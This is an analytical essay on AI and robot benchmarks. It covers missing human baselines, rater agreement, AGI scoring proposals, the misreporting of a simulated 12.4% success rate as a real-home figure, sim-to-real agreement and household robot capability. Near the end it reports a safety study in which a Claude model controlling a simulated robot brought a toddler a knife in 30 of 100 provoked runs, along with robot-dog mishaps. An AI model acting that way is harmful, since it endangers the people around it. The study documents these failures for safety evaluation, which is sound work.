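Zhang and colleagues assumed that people could reliably do these activities, so they did not test any people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. People missed about 8% of the questions about space in the test by Cheng and colleagues, even though at least three reviewers had checked every task. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue that accurate claims about machines depend on rigorous comparisons with people on the same task. The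 household benchmark should ideally test children as well as adults, because its rationale comes from child development. If most six-year-olds could not pack the simulated suitcase, the task would be hard to call a milestone of early childhood.

### Agreement between raters

Human experts may have scored some of the tables and block structures. If two experts would score the same table very differently, the table-setting scores depend partly on who did the rating. GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by only two points on this task, so if different experts rated the two models' tables, a small difference in strictness could reverse their order.

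The usual check is to have two people rate the same items independently. The share of identical ratings is a poor summary, because raters can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters most when nearly everything fails. Suppose two raters each reject 90% of the tables. Even if they decided at random, they would agree on 82% of them. An observed agreement of 85% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.17.

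Experts often disagree even when they have detailed instructions. For *Measuring what Matters*, two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. Their average kappa (agreement corrected for chance, treating every answer as equally likely) was 0.52, which for a question with two possible answers means they agreed about 76% of the time. Whether a tea table is neat seems at least as open to interpretation as whether a paper defines its terms. A second set of ratings for about 50 tables would take little work and would show how reliable the table-setting scores are.

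### From low scores to a lack of general intelligence

Zhang and colleagues treat the low scores as evidence of a gap between current models and general intelligence. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. A generally intelligent system can perform composite tasks that require a wide range of abilities.
2. A system that can perform such tasks would score well on these eight tasks under these conditions.
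3. The 17 models scored poorly.
4. Therefore, none of the 17 models is generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the argument is stronger than the weak domain labels might suggest, because the eight tasks don't have to represent all of intelligence. Although passing all eight would not prove that a system is general, failing even one proves that it is not, as long as every general system would pass that test. A defender of the argument can therefore ignore the jigsaw and the buttons and rely on tidying alone. Nearly every adult can decide where a shirt belongs, and the simulator picks it up on command, yet no model put away even a quarter of the items correctly.

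A blind person is a counterexample to the first premise, because they would fail any task that provides the information only as pictures, yet they are no less intelligent for it. A paralyzed person, who cannot tidy a room, is a weaker counterexample, because they could tell somebody else where to put things, which is close to what the models had to do. The premise therefore has to be that a general system can do the tasks when it receives the information in a form it can use. It should probably also allow for practice, because people need time to get used to unfamiliar controls.

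The second premise is the weakest because it depends on how well adults would score on tidying through the same interface. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 23.22, the best of the 17 models. That would be a serious failure if adults scored 90, but if they scored 30, it would be close to human performance and the premise would be false. Adults would probably score much nearer to 90, given how well people did in the test by Cheng and colleagues, but that test had different tasks and controls.

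The third premise is mostly true, but not for every task. GPT-5 scored 69.06 on the gift task, and two thoughtful people could easily disagree about a third of the presents. The premise also covers only 17 models from 2025 or earlier, so the conclusion does not extend to models from late 2026.

The argument therefore makes it plausible that these models lacked something most people have, but proving it requires a human baseline. Even if the models were proven to be weak at tidying, this would show that they lacked general intelligence only if general intelligence includes whatever they were missing.

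### Two proposals for scoring general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research on human ability tests. Its AGI score covers ten domains worth 10% each, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

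Hendrycks and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to the household benchmark. They prefer tests of narrow abilities because a system can sometimes solve a broad task by using a strength to make up for a weakness. Narrow tests make it easier to identify which ability is missing. Composite tasks are still useful, because a system could pass every narrow test and still fail to combine those abilities to pack a suitcase.

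They also leave out motor skills, because they want to measure the mind and not the body it controls. By contrast, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) defines a measure of generality that gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of the cognitive domains, so a system with perfect reasoning but no ability to sense or move would score only 50%. The household tasks fall between these two definitions, because the models had to perceive and plan but the simulator handled most of the movement.

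*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also finds that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model that can answer every question about where household items belong, but never starts tidying by itself, might count as general under their definition but would fall short under the Tong Test.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. A system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds this concern into the number itself. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, he uses the generalized mean

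*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

The generalized mean is the ordinary average at *p* = 1, the geometric mean at *p* = 0 and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. Low scores count for more as *p* falls. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give) to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

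The motivation is sound, since excellent mathematics does not make up for having no long-term memory. But the exact numbers are partly arbitrary. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 has one zero among its ten scores, so making the replacement a thousand times larger would double GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 32%.

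Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on two different tests have no reason to match, and a harder test would have favored the lower average. The support would be stronger if his measure predicted the ranking of many models on new tasks better than a plain average does.

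On the eight household tasks, his measure would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 24.5 to about 16.4. Most of the drop comes from the button and jigsaw tasks, whose scores are the least trustworthy. The steps between scores suggest that the button task has 60 items and the counting task has 50. If so, one more correct answer on the button task would raise the 16.4 by about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.1 for one more on the counting task.

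## What do simulator scores say about robots in real homes?

People also use household benchmarks to judge how close robots are to doing chores in real homes. One widely repeated figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to the highlights of its technical performance chapter, robots succeed in "only 12% of real household tasks".

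The highlight gives no source. The only matching result in the chapter's robotics section, more than 40 pages later, is the winner's 12.4% success rate in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. In that section, Stanford HAI correctly describes BEHAVIOR-1K, the benchmark used in the challenge, as "a simulation benchmark", so no robot was tested in a real home.

The highlight contrasts "predictable lab settings" with "unpredictable household environments", but both of its figures come from simulations. Its example of a predictable setting is RLBench, a simulation in which the best method succeeds 89.4% of the time. RLBench's 18 tasks are short, such as stacking items, while BEHAVIOR's are long. The two figures therefore suggest that long chores are harder than short ones in a simulator, but they don't measure the difference between laboratories and homes. One could still defend the word "real" on the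 grounds that BEHAVIOR's tasks come from surveys of what people want robots to do.

### From 12% to 88%

The qualifications soon disappeared on Stanford's own website. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) repeats the phrase "real household tasks" and adds folding clothing and washing dishes as examples, though the chapter's account of BEHAVIOR-1K mentions neither. *Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the web version of the chapter highlights, puts the 12% claim next to a chart of RLBench results and does not mention BEHAVIOR-1K.

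A day after Lynch's summary, Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, subtracted the figure from 100 and applied the resulting 88% failure rate to humanoid robots. Ticong names BEHAVIOR-1K and gives the 12.4% figure, but describes only RLBench as a simulation. The United Nations University wrote that robots fail "nearly 9 in 10 real household tasks". TechCentral.ie's *Robot Reading* used the 12% as a reason to call the robot butler science fiction.

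By October, the Chinese trade site RFID世界网 had attributed the number to Musk in the title of an article, *马斯克：机器人成功率仅12.4%* (2026; "Musk: robots' success rate is only 12.4%"). The article's text attributes the figure to Stanford and presents it as the success rate of humanoid robots in real homes, compared with 89.4% in the laboratory.

| | What the challenge measured | What the headlines imply |
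|---|---|---|
| Place | Simulated homes | Real homes |
| Tasks | 50 long activities, each from ten starting arrangements | Household tasks in general |
| Progress | 12.4% of attempts finished, about 26% of goal conditions met | Failure in the other 88% |
| System | The best of 18 entries, a policy trained on human demonstrations | Robots in general, or humanoids |

The 12.4% is also a share of attempts, not of tasks, so it doesn't mean that the winning policy can do 12% of chores and can't do the rest. The score measures a trained robot policy, so it is weak evidence about language models like those that Zhang and colleagues tested.

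Scores in this challenge don't support the headlines' conclusion about robots in real homes. The 2026 winner completed 48.2% of its attempts, and the same reasoning would imply that robots now succeed in nearly half of real household tasks, four times as many as a year earlier. Few people would accept that.

The same policy might do better or worse in a real kitchen, so none of this means that the true figure for real homes is higher than 12%.

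### Why a simulator can be too easy or too hard

Many simulators leave out much of what makes chores difficult, such as gripping a cup or working out where the cup is from camera images. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* lists friction, soft materials and lighting among the details that can make a robot fail in reality at a task that is easy in simulation.

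In an experiment at Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026, *Claude plays robotics*) had language models control a simulated robot arm in kitchen scenes. When they added a cursor that the model could place on the camera image to learn which object was there and how far away it was, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A simulator can provide this information exactly, but a real robot has to estimate it.

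Simulators can also be paused while the model chooses its next action, as Berman and colleagues did with theirs. They calculate that balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands per second, while the models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Slow replies matter less for a robot arm fixed to a table, because it can't fall over.

When the same team had models control a real robot dog, some of the mistakes involved things a simulated room may not contain. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered the robot toward the door at speed until the researchers stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can but wrongly classed it as out of the robot's way, and the robot dragged the can along for a couple of meters.

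A simulator can also make a task harder than it is in reality. *X2Real* (2026) rebuilt a real test booth in simulation, matching the lights, objects and robot by hand. One policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts but never succeeded in the simulator. It had not trained on simulated data, so the simulator's images may have differed too much from its training images. *X2Real* also mentions the simulator and the controller as possible causes.

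Awkward controls have a similar effect. When Berman and colleagues had language models steer the arm directly, the best one completed 5.5% of its attempts. All the models did far better when a trained policy proposed the movements and they only had to accept or change them. A company selling a robot would presumably include such a policy, so a test without one can underestimate the product.

### How well do simulated and real results agree?

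Researchers can measure the agreement by running the same policies in both places. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, they usually report two numbers. Let *x*ᵢ be the real success rate of policy *i* and *y*ᵢ its simulated one. The Pearson correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²],

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. The second number, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), concerns the order of the policies. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and take the largest difference in real success among them, or zero if there are none. They then average over all policies.

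Simulated scores can be far too high even when the correlation and MMRV are both perfect. Suppose three robots succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality, and 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in a simulator. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, but the simulator overstates the weakest robot's success rate by 30 percentage points.

Published correlations between simulator scores and real-robot results are often high. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 real attempts from RoboArena, a shared evaluation of real robots. There were fewer real attempts at opening and closing things, and those results are less certain. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that RoboArena depends on volunteers to compare policies and that some teams left their assigned comparisons unfinished. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation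 of 0.91 for four kinds of policy on three tasks, and its simulated success rates were also close to the real ones.

In other studies, simulated and real scores differ more, and not always in the same direction. *DREAM* (2026) compared three policies on two tasks. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in every case but one, although the simulator ranked the policies in the correct order on both tasks. This is modest evidence that it ranks policies reliably, since random rankings would be correct on both tasks one time in 36. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four policies on four tasks, and its simulated scores were slightly too high. So no standard correction turns a simulated score into a real one.

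The agreement also depends on the task. *X2Real* compares one policy's simulated and real results across tasks, and reports a correlation of 0.96 for general tasks but only 0.74 with three precision tasks included. In a linear fit, the simulated results therefore account for 92% of the variation in real success in the first case and 55% in the second. The policy can also behave differently in the two settings even when its scores are similar. On one task, it succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but did the task in different ways.

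Small samples limit all these comparisons. *Interactive World Simulator* used 20 starting positions per task, and a robot that succeeds in ten of 20 attempts could have a true success rate from 27% to 73%. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) ran 16 to 27 attempts for each version of a policy. Its simulator still tracked changes in performance during training. On a toy-packing task, one policy peaked after 5,000 training steps and was much worse by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality.

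These studies support using a good simulator to compare similar policies on short tasks, but they give much weaker support for treating 12.4% as a success rate in real homes. Several of their simulators copied particular real scenes, whereas the BEHAVIOR Challenge and the eight-task benchmark use invented homes with no real counterpart to check against. The studies' tasks were also mostly short, such as packing toys or pushing a block, and small differences between the simulator and reality could add up over a long chore.

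Progress in a simulator may not carry over to real robots either. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between a simulator and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its simulated score. A developer may end up tuning the robot to the simulator's quirks. The team responded by testing a single task in many automatically generated rooms, which makes this harder to do.

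### What real robots can do, chore by chore

Another approach is to skip the simulator and examine the evidence on how well robots do each chore. Rivière and Denain (2026) did this in *Where Autonomy Works*, published in February for the research group Epoch AI. They gave each task one of five ratings, from "early research stage" to "production deployment", based on the reliability, speed, cost and transfer (whether a robot can cope with homes and objects it has not seen before) of the robot that did best at it.

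| Chore | Rating | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | About 5 times slower than a person for towels, at least 10 for jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow, with videos sped up as much as 10 times | New homes and items |
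| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job | From 40% slower to more than 4 times slower | Partial |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot has closed the bag | About 10 times slower | None shown |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and water on the leaves | Up to 2 times slower | None shown |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Fragments only | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None shown |

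None of the six chores had reached even the pilot stage in homes. The table is still more useful than a single percentage to someone who mainly wants help with laundry. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle, because a home changes constantly and owners don't want to retrain a robot whenever they buy new pans. They think speed matters less, since a robot can work while its owner is out.

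Prices ranged from $13,500 for the humanoid that watered plants to $130,000 for one that folded towels. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market even at around $20,000.

The closest example of a deployed household skill was commercial towel folding. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the results were acceptable. However, a family's laundry is more varied than a load of towels.

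The review's main weakness is that much of its evidence comes from companies' own demonstrations. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a carefully arranged scene. Rivière and Denain guard against this by not assuming transfer unless a company has shown it, but they can't calculate a success rate from a video. Their ratings are also ten months old. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August that start-ups were beginning to test humanoids for home use, and that experts expected wider adoption to take years.

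### Language models and a stick of butter

Most of the robots in that review run on trained robot policies. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) instead tested language models on a small wheeled robot without arms. The robot had to deliver butter that a person put on its tray. The model could drive, turn, take photos, look at a map and send messages, so it needed no motor skill beyond simple steering.

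Each model attempted six tasks, five times each. Three people who did not know the tasks or the building operated the robot through a web page, with the same tools as the models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
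| Wait until someone has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Andon Labs designed the interface for language models. People were slower with it but still completed nearly everything, so awkward controls cannot explain most of the gap.

The ranking is much less certain, because Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick (which averaged 7% here) finished in the same order in the simulated home of Zhang and colleagues. This is weak evidence in the simulator's favor, since the order of three models would match by chance one time in six.

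Scores from physical tests can also be misleading. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% on route planning to luck, because the robot drifted around a corner after repeated failures and ended up close enough to its goal. In the package task, Claude tentatively identified the right bag, then got lost while moving to get a better view. It scored zero, although checking before answering is sensible.

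Results on the separate tasks were also a poor guide to performance on the full delivery. Grok 4 failed every attempt at the separate tasks of noticing that the recipient had moved, waiting for the pickup and planning the long route, yet it completed the full delivery in two of five attempts. The full delivery had no limit on the distance per move and let the robot ask up to ten questions, which may be why it was easier than the separate tasks suggest.

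Andon Labs does not appear to have published Butter-Bench scores for 2026 models. The closest newer evidence comes from tests with the robot dog. Berman and colleagues asked several models to walk it once around an office corridor using only its camera, and every model failed, usually because it misjudged a turn or lost track of where it was. In a related test by Anthropic, Claude could get a robot dog behind a beach ball and knock the ball toward home, but could not control the ball well. Both tests predate the strongest current models.

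### What a buyer, a regulator or a forecaster needs

A buyer needs to know how a robot does on the chores in their own home, what happens when it fails, and how much help it requires. We can combine these in a rough formula for the time a robot saves per week:

*V* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (*p*ᵢ*b*ᵢ − Σₖ *q*ᵢₖ*c*ₖ − *h*ᵢ).

Here *f*ᵢ is how often chore *i* comes up, *p*ᵢ is the chance that the robot succeeds at it, and *b*ᵢ is the time a success saves. The robot fails at chore *i* in way *k* with probability *q*ᵢₖ, and that failure causes a loss of *c*ₖ. People spend an average time of *h*ᵢ helping the robot with the chore.

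A benchmark that reports only success rates can rank one robot above another that would save its owner more time. Suppose a chore comes up ten times a week and each success saves 15 minutes. Robot A succeeds 80% of the time, and when it fails it stops and its owner loses five minutes. Robot B succeeds 90% of the time. Half of its failures are like A's, but the other half break something and take two hours to deal with. If neither needs other help, A saves an average of 110 minutes a week and B saves about 73.

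A robot may get help from a remote operator whom the buyer never sees. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for six months, but Rivière and Denain note that many unusual situations required a remote human operator. The buyer should ask how often this happens, because a success rate that includes remote help measures the robot and its operators together. Remote help also means that a stranger may sometimes be looking through a camera in the home.

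For a regulator, rare and serious failures matter more than the average score. ResponsibleRobotBench has 23 tasks with electrical, fire, chemical and human-related hazards, and counts a task as successful only if the robot completes it safely. GPT-4o, now an old model, had the best score, 64%.

Newer models can also be unsafe in ways that text-based tests miss. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only described what they would do, but when Claude Haiku 5.5 controlled a simulated robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures and warn that the results are not real-world rates. A regulator can use the results to identify possible accidents, but needs records from actual use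 to learn how common those accidents are.

A benchmark of ordinary size cannot show that serious accidents are rare. If a robot completes *n* independent attempts without one, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Each finalist in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge made 500 attempts. Even if a robot had no serious accidents in that many attempts, its true rate could be as high as 0.6%, which at ten chores a day is one accident about every 17 days on average.

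Forecasters need repeated measurements on the same tasks, preferably with real robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot-control benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by late November. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index. Playground, which sells evaluations, reports that robots are still slow and most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

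Forecasts about household robots have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed a set of chores, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, to be too hard for robots without a sense of touch. Robots did them within months, and in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras alone. Still, when Rivière and Denain reviewed the robot that used the key, it was about five times slower than a person, and its makers had not shown that it could open any other lock.
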